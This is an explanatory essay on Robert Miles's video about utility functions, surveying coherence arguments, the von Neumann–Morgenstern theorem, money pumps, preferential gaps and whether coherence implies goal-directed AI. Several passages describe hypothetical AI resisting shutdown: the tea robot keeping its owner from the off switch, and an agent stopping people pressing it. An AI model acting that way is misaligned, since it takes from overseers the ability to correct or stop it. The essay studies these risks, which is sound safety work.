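# Robert Miles's "What's the Use of Utility Functions?": consistent preferences, utility functions and AI

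## The video's argument from preferences to a utility function

*What's the Use of Utility Functions?* is a 2017 YouTube video by Robert Miles, a science communicator who explains AI safety, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists use utility functions to model people's choices, and AI researchers use them to describe a machine's goals. Miles argues that every agent with consistent preferences has a utility function that describes it, whatever its design, and that this makes utility functions a good way to think about AI.

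The video came out in the same year as several of Miles's appearances on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. Computerphile's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2017) began a series with him on AI safety research on 28 February. Computerphile's *AI "Stop Button" Problem* (2017) followed on 3 March and discussed how to fit an off switch to a general AI, meaning one that can act across many kinds of problem. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), Miles returned to an example from his Computerphile work in which someone builds a robot whose only goal is to get a cup of tea onto their desk. The robot will knock over a vase in its way because nobody told it that vases matter, and it will keep its owner away from the off switch because it can't bring the tea if it is turned off.

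This reasoning assumes that the robot scores outcomes and pursues the one with the highest score. The video answers the objection that an AI need not have a utility function. People don't consult one when they make decisions, and many AI designs don't explicitly include one. If the assumption is wrong, the problem with the tea robot might come from one unusual design that engineers could avoid.

### From preferences to a ranking

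Miles first shows what a utility function would look like by assigning numbers to three world states, which are complete descriptions of the world at one moment. He gives 10 to a state in which he is enjoying a good cup of tea, 9 to one in which he has run out of milk, so the tea is a bit worse, and −1000 to one in which wasps are stinging him.

Miles starts with preferences alone, without numbers, to answer the natural objection that what people care about is too complicated to fit on one scale. An agent that prefers A to B ranks A above B, and an agent that is indifferent ranks them exactly equal, so even a small improvement to either would decide the choice. Miles then requires an agent's preferences to meet two conditions, and the numbers follow from those conditions.

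The first condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. This is a substantive assumption because it rules out preferential gaps, which some philosophers think agents can have. An agent has a preferential gap when it lacks a preference between two options and would still lack one if one of them were slightly improved. An agent facing two options will end up doing something, but picking one doesn't show that it prefers that option or is indifferent between the two.

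The second condition is transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. Miles defends it with a traveller and three cities, Amsterdam, Beijing and Cairo. Wherever the traveller is, he would rather be in the next city on the circuit, so he keeps buying tickets. Every third flight brings him back to where he started, having spent time and money. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump. It is a practical reason to think that a competent agent wouldn't have such preferences, at least if it cares only about where it is and not about the flights.

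If both conditions hold, all the options can be ranked in a single order from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each option can then be given a number, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for ties, and this assignment is a utility function. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so it applies to a brain, a neural network or a set of hand-written rules, as long as its preferences meet both conditions. This is how Miles answers the objection about designs. His argument requires only that some utility function fits the machine's preferences, even if nobody wrote one into the machine.

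Poole and Mackworth (2023) also teach this material in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1*, where they expect students to be able to justify using utility and to know the assumptions behind measures of preference.

The other half of the objection was that people seem to get by well enough without consistent preferences. Miles accepts that people are inconsistent but regards this as a defect that a more capable system would have less of. The reference entry *utility functions* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, similarly says that human drives are not coherent and that even people with a strong interest in the concept have trouble working out their own function. It also says that an agent with a utility function must always prefer higher-utility outcomes.

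Consistent preferences can be shown mathematically to yield a utility function, but the claim that capable agents will have consistent preferences is a prediction. It rests on the idea that inconsistency harms the agent. The traveller example shows this harm for circular preferences. It doesn't show that incomplete preferences do similar harm, so the case for completeness is weaker than the case for transitivity.

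Miles concludes that an effective agent will behave as if it had a utility function, so that function needs to be the right one. He explains this warning more fully in his Clearer Thinking interview, with the example of a company that tells an AI to maximize the company's bank balance. Because money, time and matter are all limited, the AI could nearly always raise the balance a little by sacrificing something else. He thinks patching the function doesn't help much, because if it protects the twenty things its designers care about most, the AI can still sacrifice the twenty-first.

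### Why a consistent ranking gives numbers

The mathematical step has a short proof when there are finitely many options. For each option x, let u(x) be the number of options the agent ranks equal to or below x, including x itself. Then the agent ranks x at least as high as y exactly when u(x) is at least as large as u(y).

Suppose first that the agent ranks x at least as high as y. If an option z counts towards y's total, then y ranks at least as high as z, and by transitivity so does x. Every option counted for y is therefore also counted for x, so u(x) is at least u(y).

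Now suppose that the agent does not rank x at least as high as y. By completeness, it then prefers y to x. The argument in the previous paragraph, with x and y swapped, shows that y's count includes everything in x's count. But y's count also includes y itself, which x's count does not. So u(y) is larger than u(x) by at least one, and the numbers again agree with the preferences, which completes the proof.

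Of Miles's three world states, good tea ranks at least as high as all three, tea without milk ranks at least as high as two, and the wasps rank at least as high as only themselves, so the utilities are 3, 2 and 1.

No utility function can represent the traveller's preferences, because they aren't transitive. Each city beats one other city and ties with itself, so each gets a count of 2. Equal numbers would mean that he is indifferent between the cities, but he strictly prefers one in every pair. Any other numbers would fail too, because each city's number would have to be smaller than the next one's all the way round the cycle, and so smaller than itself. A utility function also can't represent incomplete preferences, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. For any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a utility function always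 implies preference or indifference.

The proof produces one set of numbers, but any other set in the same order represents the same preferences. For example, 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced with 10, 9 and −1000, or with a million, zero and −5. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal, because only the order of the numbers carries information. So far, then, the claim that wasps are *much* worse than tea without milk has no defined meaning.

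With infinitely many options, the result can fail. Suppose an agent always prefers more tea, and prefers more milk only when the amounts of tea are equal. Both amounts can be any real number between 0 and 1. These preferences are complete and transitive, and are called lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary. No utility function fits them. For each amount of tea, the option with full milk would need a higher number than the option with no milk, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different amounts of tea can't overlap, because the agent always prefers more tea. Every gap contains a fraction, so each amount of tea would have its own fraction. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

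In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved, roughly, that preferences which are complete, transitive and continuous always have a utility function. Continuity means that tiny changes to the options don't suddenly reverse a strict preference. Preferences in which a drop of extra tea outweighs any amount of milk break this condition. The exception barely weakens Miles's argument as applied to computers, because a machine with finite memory can only tell finitely many options apart, and the counting proof covers that case.

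### Why a ranking does not settle choices under risk

Real agents can rarely choose a world state directly. They choose actions, and each action might lead to several outcomes. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent can't calculate this average from the order of its preferences alone.

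Suppose an agent can choose between tea without milk for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of good tea and a 1% chance of wasps. With Miles's numbers, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −0.1 and the certain tea has a utility of 9, so the agent turns the gamble down. With the numbers from the counting proof, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 and the certain tea has a utility of 2, so the agent takes the gamble.

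| Good tea | Tea without milk | Wasps | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice | Wasp risk at which the agent is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | −1000 | −0.1 | Certain tea | 1 in 1,010 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.98 | Gamble | 1 in 2 |

The two agents rank the three world states identically but differ greatly in how much risk they will take. So the video's two conditions, completeness and transitivity over world states, don't determine what an agent will do when the outcome is uncertain. They don't even guarantee that it maximises expected utility on *some* set of numbers. An agent could rank every world state consistently and still judge each gamble by its worst possible outcome. It would refuse the gamble at any wasp risk, even one in a billion, whereas an expected utility maximiser with any finite numbers for the three outcomes would accept once the risk was small enough.

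### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what else an agent needs. They wanted, in a passage that the lecture slides *expected utility* reproduce, "the mathematically complete principles which define 'rational behavior'" in an economy. Their theorem, which they proved in 1947, concerns preferences over gambles, with a sure thing counting as a gamble that has only one outcome. It has four axioms:

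- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it ranks gamble A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
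- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical, and likewise for indifference.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when we can assign utilities to the outcomes such that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Continuity determines the numbers. Good tea, the best outcome, is given a utility of 1, and wasps, the worst, a utility of 0. The utility of tea without milk is then the probability of good tea at which the agent is indifferent between having tea without milk for certain and taking a gamble between good tea and wasps. For an agent with Miles's numbers, that probability is 1009/1010, or about 0.999, so it refuses the gamble above, which offers good tea with a probability of only 0.99. An agent with the numbers 3, 2 and 1 is indifferent at 0.5, so it accepts the gamble.

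Independence then extends this to every other gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides between tea without milk and wasps. The agent is indifferent between the milkless tea and a 0.999 chance of good tea, so by independence it doesn't mind if that chance replaces the milkless tea in the coin toss. Only good tea and wasps then remain, and the chance of good tea is half of 0.999, or 0.4995. That is also the expected utility of the original coin toss. The same replacement turns a gamble with any number of outcomes into a gamble between the best thing and the worst, and by independence the agent prefers whichever gamble gives the best thing the higher chance.

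These utilities carry more information than a ranking does. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, gives an example in which having no ice cream has a utility of 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. The agent prefers certain vanilla to a 50% chance of chocolate (expected utility 4), but prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (5.6) to certain vanilla. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 5 to each, changes neither choice. Lowering vanilla to 1 keeps the order of the three options but reverses the first choice, because it changes the relative size of the steps between them. In the original example, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

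The extra axioms are open to dispute as well. Continuity implies that an agent will accept a small enough risk of any outcome, however bad, when there is something to gain. Someone designing a safe AI might want it to refuse any risk of certain outcomes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safety requires giving up both continuity and completeness. "Non-Archimedean" utilities are ones on which some differences outweigh any number of others. They consider two design problems, an assistant that has to learn what a human wants and an agent that has to shut down. If they are right, the theorem doesn't apply to some of the agents most worth building, because their designers would deliberately give them preferences that violate its axioms.

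Miles's own later account of utility maximisers is more guarded than the video's conclusion. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he says the utility function can score either world states or histories, a history being the whole sequence of world states and actions over time. He says of the maximiser that "nothing in the real world actually behaves this way" and presents it as a simplification that researchers use to think with. He also shows why the move from certain outcomes to expected ones matters. Suppose the bank-account AI gains no utility from money beyond the first million. If it could be certain of its results, it would be indifferent between all the plans that reach a million. But it is never quite certain, so a plan that makes the million slightly more likely always scores slightly higher. Even with its utility capped, the AI therefore still maximises the probability of reaching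 the million, and it might aim for billions to be on the safe side or build machinery to check the balance over and over.

A proof that the right numbers exist also does little to help designers find them. *Constructing a utility function*, a section of a textbook on planning algorithms, notes that designers mostly have to work by trial and error, repeatedly checking the function against the preferences, and that in the vast majority of applications they write one down without regard to the axioms. Many AI developers now try to learn the function from people instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the main methods for doing this, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs), all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Developers who use these methods therefore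 rely on the people giving feedback to have consistent preferences, whereas Miles's argument needed only the machine's preferences to be consistent.

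## Whether an agent with inconsistent or incomplete preferences must lose

The argument behind Miles's flying traveller is about ten years older than his video. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) described a driver who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The driver goes round in a loop, wasting time and energy. Omohundro called this kind of weakness a vulnerability, because it uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective.

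Omohundro preferred this starting point to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A machine that evolved in some complicated way has no obvious reason to satisfy a list of axioms, so he thought it more convincing to show that violating them leaves the machine worse off. He also expected self-improving machines to go further than animals in removing such weaknesses. He recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution only corrects mistakes in situations that occur, and the bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. A machine that can rewrite itself could look for its vulnerabilities in advance. He claimed as a theorem that an agent without vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser, and repeated the claim in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*.

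Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea. In a 2016 talk he argued that an agent which avoids certain self-defeating behaviours will behave as if it has a utility function. His 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a large family of theorems that all lead to expected utility. AI safety researchers use the term "coherence argument" for the claim that capable agents will act as if maximising expected utility, because otherwise they would follow dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The video's traveller example is a short version of this argument. The critics discussed here are responding to the general argument rather than to Miles.

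### Money pumps for circular preferences

Suppose each flight costs €100 and the traveller always cares enough about the next city to pay. One circuit, from Amsterdam to Beijing to Cairo and back to Amsterdam, costs him €300. If he starts with €3,000, he runs out of money after ten circuits.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book defending the expected utility axioms, that an agent can't escape a money pump by refusing to pay for anything. Someone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so he would pay some price to get it, if only a cent.

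This traveller treats every flight as if it were the last one on offer. Suppose instead that he knows beforehand there will be exactly three flights, and reasons backwards from the last one. In Cairo he would take the last flight, since he prefers Amsterdam. In Beijing, flying on to Cairo would therefore mean ending up in Amsterdam €300 poorer, and he would rather stay in Beijing. So he buys only the ticket to Beijing, and the money pump fails because he has spent €100 on something he wanted.

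Gustafsson accepts this and repairs the pump by putting the payment first. In a version for the traveller, a travel agent finds him in Amsterdam and makes up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay €100 and stay in Amsterdam.
2. Fly to Cairo for free.
3. Fly to Beijing for free.

If the last offer came, he would take it, because he prefers Beijing to Amsterdam. The second offer is therefore a choice between Cairo and Beijing, and he would take Cairo. The first offer is then a choice between Cairo and Amsterdam with €100 less, and he takes Amsterdam because he prefers it by more than €100. This time his foresight leads him to pay to stay where he already was, although he could have stayed for free by refusing every offer. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson raises the loss above a million dollars.

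An agent could still escape by treating "Amsterdam, when I could have kept it for free" as a different and worse outcome than Amsterdam. Gustafsson replies that if people may divide up outcomes however they like, no series of choices could count as irrational. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. That rule is reasonable for a theory of rationality but less useful for predicting a machine, which might care about differences that no rational person would.

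### Preferential gaps

Circular preferences expose an agent to losses if someone makes the right offers. Incomplete preferences are a harder case. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who published a critique of coherence arguments in 2023, describes a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the owner prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg. She then has a preferential gap and isn't indifferent between the two.

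A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg with a dollar less. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and may swap it for B, because it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then swap B for A−, because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It now has the egg and one dollar less than it started with. Each swap was compatible with its preferences, but together they form a dominated strategy.

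Unlike the traveller in the repaired pump, whose preferences required him to pay, this agent could have refused either swap without going against any preference. Gustafsson agrees that the scheme isn't a plausible way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter might only end up swapping an album for an egg.

Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the risk. Under this rule, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it swapped it for B. Since A− is worse than A, the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album, which by its own preferences is no worse than the egg.

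The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would make the agent act against a preference only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that thinks ahead would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

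Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which an agent with a gap has to pay. He argues that the two swaps above are irrational together, so at least one of them must be irrational by itself. It can't be the second, because by then A is gone, and only the options still open should affect a choice. So the mistake was giving up A. From this he derives a rule of precaution, that an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so could leave it with something worse and couldn't leave it with anything better.

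Now the owner of the egg gets up to four offers, and accepting one ends the series. If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg at no cost.

| Offer | Accepting leaves her with | Refusing could leave her with | What precaution requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, $1 poorer | Egg, $2 poorer, or album | Accept |
| 2 | Egg, $2 poorer | Album | Nothing |
| 3 | Album | Album, $1 poorer, or egg | Accept |
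| 4 | Album, $1 poorer | Egg | Nothing |

The reasoning in the table starts with the last offer and works back to the first. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, so refusing the third risks leaving her with the album and a dollar less, and she would accept it. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between the album and the egg at a cost of $2, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer thus risks a loss of $2 and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg at a cost of $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free.

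Thornley rejects the premise that past options are irrelevant. An agent that follows his rule won't pay a dollar for the album at the fourth offer, because it has just turned down the chance to get it for free. For the same reason, it won't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1. If it refuses the first offer, it can then end up only with the egg or the album, without paying for either, so it has no reason to pay.

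Gustafsson regards an option that is no longer available as a sunk cost, which a rational person should ignore. But he is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas a coherence argument has to show what advanced machines will do, and on that question Thornley has the better case. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid losses without ever acting against its preferences, so it is hard to see why a capable machine wouldn't do this. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

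### Whether there are coherence theorems

Thornley also drew the blunter conclusion that there are no coherence theorems. He defines a coherence theorem as a proof that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve trades or losses. People also cite the complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

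Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had criticised coherence arguments, replied with a short theorem. It concerns an agent that can state, for any two possible worlds, how much it would pay to move from one to the other, and that never makes a series of paid moves that brings it back to where it began. If this agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it won't pay to go from 3 to 1. The proof is one line, because otherwise those three moves would be a money pump.

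Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but answered that it rules out only cycles, and preferences can be free of cycles without being transitive. For example, a traveller who is indifferent between Amsterdam and Beijing, and between Beijing and Cairo, but prefers Cairo to Amsterdam has intransitive preferences even though he has no cycle of strict preferences. Shah pointed out that his theorem assumes completeness, since the agent names a price for every pair of worlds.

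By the end the two men agreed on most of the substance. Both accepted that if an agent has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies, it must be representable as maximising expected utility. Both also accepted that coherence theorems can't establish that AI is dangerous without a further argument that the AI will be goal-directed. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left out an assumption, as people often do when they put mathematics into English.

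A newer result shows that maximising expected utility does not always protect an agent from dominated choices, which are worse than an available alternative whatever happens. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post from April 2026, starts from the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which derive an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. These axioms require infinitely many possible states of the world. In the simplest case, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each has probability zero even though together they have probability one. Suppose any plan is improved in every state, by a utility of 1 in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/3 in state 3 and so on. The first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and beyond them the gain is always less than a thousandth, so the expected gain is also less than a thousandth.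 The same reasoning works for the first million states, or any other finite number, so the expected gain must be zero and the agent is indifferent between the two plans, even though one is better in every state.

The post's author says that this is not a money pump, and that turning the indifference into a loss would take further assumptions. The result also disappears if probabilities over infinitely many separate events have to add up in the usual way, as they do in most applied work. A conference paper, *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), reaches a similar result. Neither result has much bearing on a machine that distinguishes finitely many states, but both show that Savage's axioms alone don't guarantee the conclusions they are used to support in coherence arguments.

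### Whether preferential gaps last

Designers may want an AI to have preferential gaps. Thornley's 2023 proposal for keeping agents willing to be shut down depends on them. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer either an early shutdown or a late one, which gives it a reason to interfere with the off switch. Exact indifference would remove that reason, but any small change to either prospect would bring it back, whereas a preferential gap would remain after small changes. Thornley therefore wants to train agents to have no preference between histories with different shutdown times, but ordinary preferences between histories with the same shutdown time. Such an agent is meant to work well while it is on and not use resources to change when it is shut down.

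The plan works only if the gaps last, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that they will. Wentworth had earlier described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto, so that the agent makes a swap only when it strictly prefers the new option. This protects the agent from swapping A for B and then B for A−. But if the agent could swap A for B and then B for a better version of A, it would miss that gain because it would refuse the first swap.

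Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such agents do follow dominated strategies, and that the members can do better by making deals. Suppose a committee of two will get one offer, which is equally likely to give the first member 10 points and take 1 from the second, or to do the reverse. With vetoes, the committee always refuses and nobody gains anything. If the members agree beforehand to accept either version, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points. A committee that has made enough deals like this behaves as if it were adding up everyone's points, so it has a single utility function and no gaps in its preferences.

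Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a different rule. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. It would take the deal in the example, since the deal is better for both members. But the gap remains where neither of two plans is better than the other. If unforeseen options turn up later, some gaps can close in practice, but Petersen shows that only a limited number can.

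Wentworth answered that this has the agent complete all its preferences at the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan, and if the plan involves keeping the off switch unpressed, the agent will stop people from pressing it. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

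Petersen's proofs are a strong answer to the question of losses, because they give a way for an agent to have gaps in its preferences and never lose by them. Wentworth's worry about shutdown is a separate one, about what the agent does after it has picked a plan. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal contains further requirements to deal with that, but Petersen's own results don't cover an agent that meets all of them. Petersen and Wentworth had not settled the matter when their exchange ended.

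### What survives of the argument

Even if completeness were secure, the coherence argument would have other problems. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts with continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and would still pay the penny if the risk were 0.01% or smaller. That may look odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, and Bales thinks an AI designed to care about wellbeing might well behave like this. (On completeness he leans the other way from Thornley and suspects that a money pump does work for predicting an AI's behaviour, though he doesn't argue the point.)

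Bales also doubts that a highly capable AI would bother to make itself immune to money pumps. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular, like the traveller's. Boards survive because hardly anyone is in a position to pump them. People who exploit others mostly use force, false information or superior knowledge, and consistent preferences don't protect against those.

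Immunity has drawbacks too. Checking every preference against every other takes a lot of computation, which could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. An AI with circular preferences might even have a reason not to build a consistent successor, because the successor would have to lack one of the AI's preferences and might then use resources to get the thing the AI likes less.

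Bales still thinks the pressure to make AI systems competent will tend to push them closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet and where someone could really exploit them. This claim is much weaker than Omohundro's theorem, but it fits the evidence better, and it is enough to support Miles's expectation that more capable systems will be less inconsistent than people are about things like flights. But it doesn't let us predict what those systems will want. Bales points out that any behaviour fits some utility function, so the prediction that an AI will maximise expected utility is informative only if we also know something about which utility functions it is likely to have.

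## Whether having a utility function makes an AI goal-directed

Bales's point that any behaviour fits some utility function is also the basis of the best-known objection to coherence arguments. Rohin Shah, who later debated the theorems with Thornley, raised the objection in December 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a post whose title originally had "imply" instead of "entail".

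Shah is willing to suppose that people won't catch a much smarter agent being inconsistent, because the agent could notice the inconsistency too, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. But he denies that it must be goal-directed, which roughly means acting to bring about particular outcomes in varied situations. The term has no agreed formal definition and Shah relies on intuition, but he only needs examples of agents that clearly aren't goal-directed. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of instructions.

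### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's utility function scores each action given the history h, which is everything that has happened so far. U(h, a) is 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot runs for three steps and can either twitch or keep still at each one. It always twitches, so we give a twitch a score of 1 and keeping still a score of 0, whatever came before. Three twitches score 3 and any other sequence scores 2 or less, so the robot perfectly maximises this utility function.

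The calculation works for any other behaviour too. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. If only the robot's own actions vary, its policy must specify an action for seven histories, one before the first step, two before the second and four before the third. With two actions available each time, there are 2⁷ = 128 policies, and Shah's recipe gives each one a utility function that it maximises. But such a function can't be used to predict what the robot will do, because filling in the ones and zeros requires already knowing that.

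The recipe needs a small fix when actions affect how long the agent keeps running. Suppose a twitch at step 10 breaks the robot, but keeping still at that step lets it run until step 100. Constant twitching then scores 10, while keeping still at step 10 and twitching at every other step scores 99. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed this out in the comments and suggested that an agent should score 0 forever once it departs from its policy. Constant twitching still scores 10, but keeping still at step 10 now scores 9. Shah agreed and said he had been assuming an agent that never stops running.

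The example also shows the difference between a robot that twitches and one that wants to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would keep still at step 10 to avoid breaking, and if it were clever enough it might stockpile spare parts. Shah accepts that a superintelligent version of that robot would be a threat. His own robot is more like a random number generator wired to some motors, and it will twitch at step 10 and break.

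### Why it matters what the function scores

Shah's recipe works because it produces a utility function that scores histories. Suppose an agent flies from Amsterdam to Beijing and back, at €100 a flight. If its utility function scores only the final world state, and more money is better, then staying at home scores higher than the round trip. A function that scores histories can give the highest score to the history that includes the trip, which is also the one most people on holiday would prefer.

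The contrast has two exceptions. A utility function that gives every world state the same number makes all policies equally good, so it also fits any behaviour. And if the world contains a complete record of the agent's past actions, a world state holds as much information as a history.

Shah thinks the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be interesting when the outcomes are world states. But utility functions over world states can't capture everything people care about, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to have one. When the outcomes are whole histories and the agent always knows what its actions will lead to, the axioms about probability don't constrain its choices. The agent's choices then only have to fit a consistent ranking of histories, and an observer can always construct one by placing the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't.

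This divides outcomes as finely as possible, which is the extreme form of an escape Gustafsson wanted to block. Gustafsson's appeal to what it is rational to care about doesn't help here, because Shah is asking what follows from intelligence alone.

### What this does to the video's conclusion

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its motors. He fully agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people rather than a consequence of the theorems.

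He also grants that an AI which explicitly represents a utility function and maximises its expected value would usually be goal-directed. A function that fits inside a machine has to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. People may also build goal-directed agents for other reasons. In later comments, Shah said they probably will, and that the success of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error with a numerical reward, had made him think this more likely.

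Miles warns that the utility function needs to be the right one. If he means that consistent preferences are enough to make an AI behave like the tea robot, Shah's objection refutes him, because the twitching robot maximises a utility function perfectly and has no reason to guard its off switch. A slightly wrong function also doesn't always lead to catastrophe. Shah imagines one that scores acceptable histories 1 and the rest 0, but mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe.

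But Miles may mean an agent that is effective at getting what it wants in the world. In that case he is assuming goal-directedness, and his conclusion is that if an AI cares how the world turns out and is good at getting its way, mistakes in what it cares about can do great harm. Shah's objection does not refute that conclusion. Reading Miles this way also fits the video more naturally, since he attaches his numbers to world states. One reviewer of Shah's post defended Yudkowsky similarly. Shah answered that readers were coming away with the stronger claim, whatever the writers had meant.

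The conditional reading makes the video a weaker answer to the objection it started from, that an AI need not have a utility function. A critic can accept that a particular AI has a utility function and still ask why it should have preferences over outcomes.

### Goals as the best way to predict a system

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, agrees with Shah's logic but proposes that a system is goal-directed when modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is the *best* way to predict it. A chess program is goal-directed by this definition because, although you could work out its next move by running its code by hand, it is much quicker to ask what you would do in its position if you wanted to win.

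To test whether the twitching robot is goal-directed, Fernandez imagines sending someone a Python program that predicts its behavior. One program just prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one that scores highest on the robot's utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. Program length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes the difference in length by at most a fixed amount.

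Shah thought this proved too much, because many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection if "best" means best for a particular person. It is weaker against the test of program length, because the length of the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on how well its owner understands it.

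Program length is hard to use because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. Another commenter noted that anyone who can compare an AI's behaviour with a maximiser's probably knows enough to check directly whether it will deceive people. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than we are to pass the test but left the argument for another post, so the proposal clarifies the missing premise without showing that it is true.

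### Pressure towards having goals

Shah's construction shows that consistency doesn't rule out any behaviour. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replies that consistency could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars behave the same way, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees on where to go.

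She applies this to an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps one that favours prices with a larger sum of prime factors. But if the assistant really has simpler preferences, for its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, then both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change it.

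Grace expects such changes to lead towards ordinary goals. If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to come to prefer one exact sequence of purchases. It will then waste less and so pursue a particular outcome more forcefully. She doesn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, and the pressure may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

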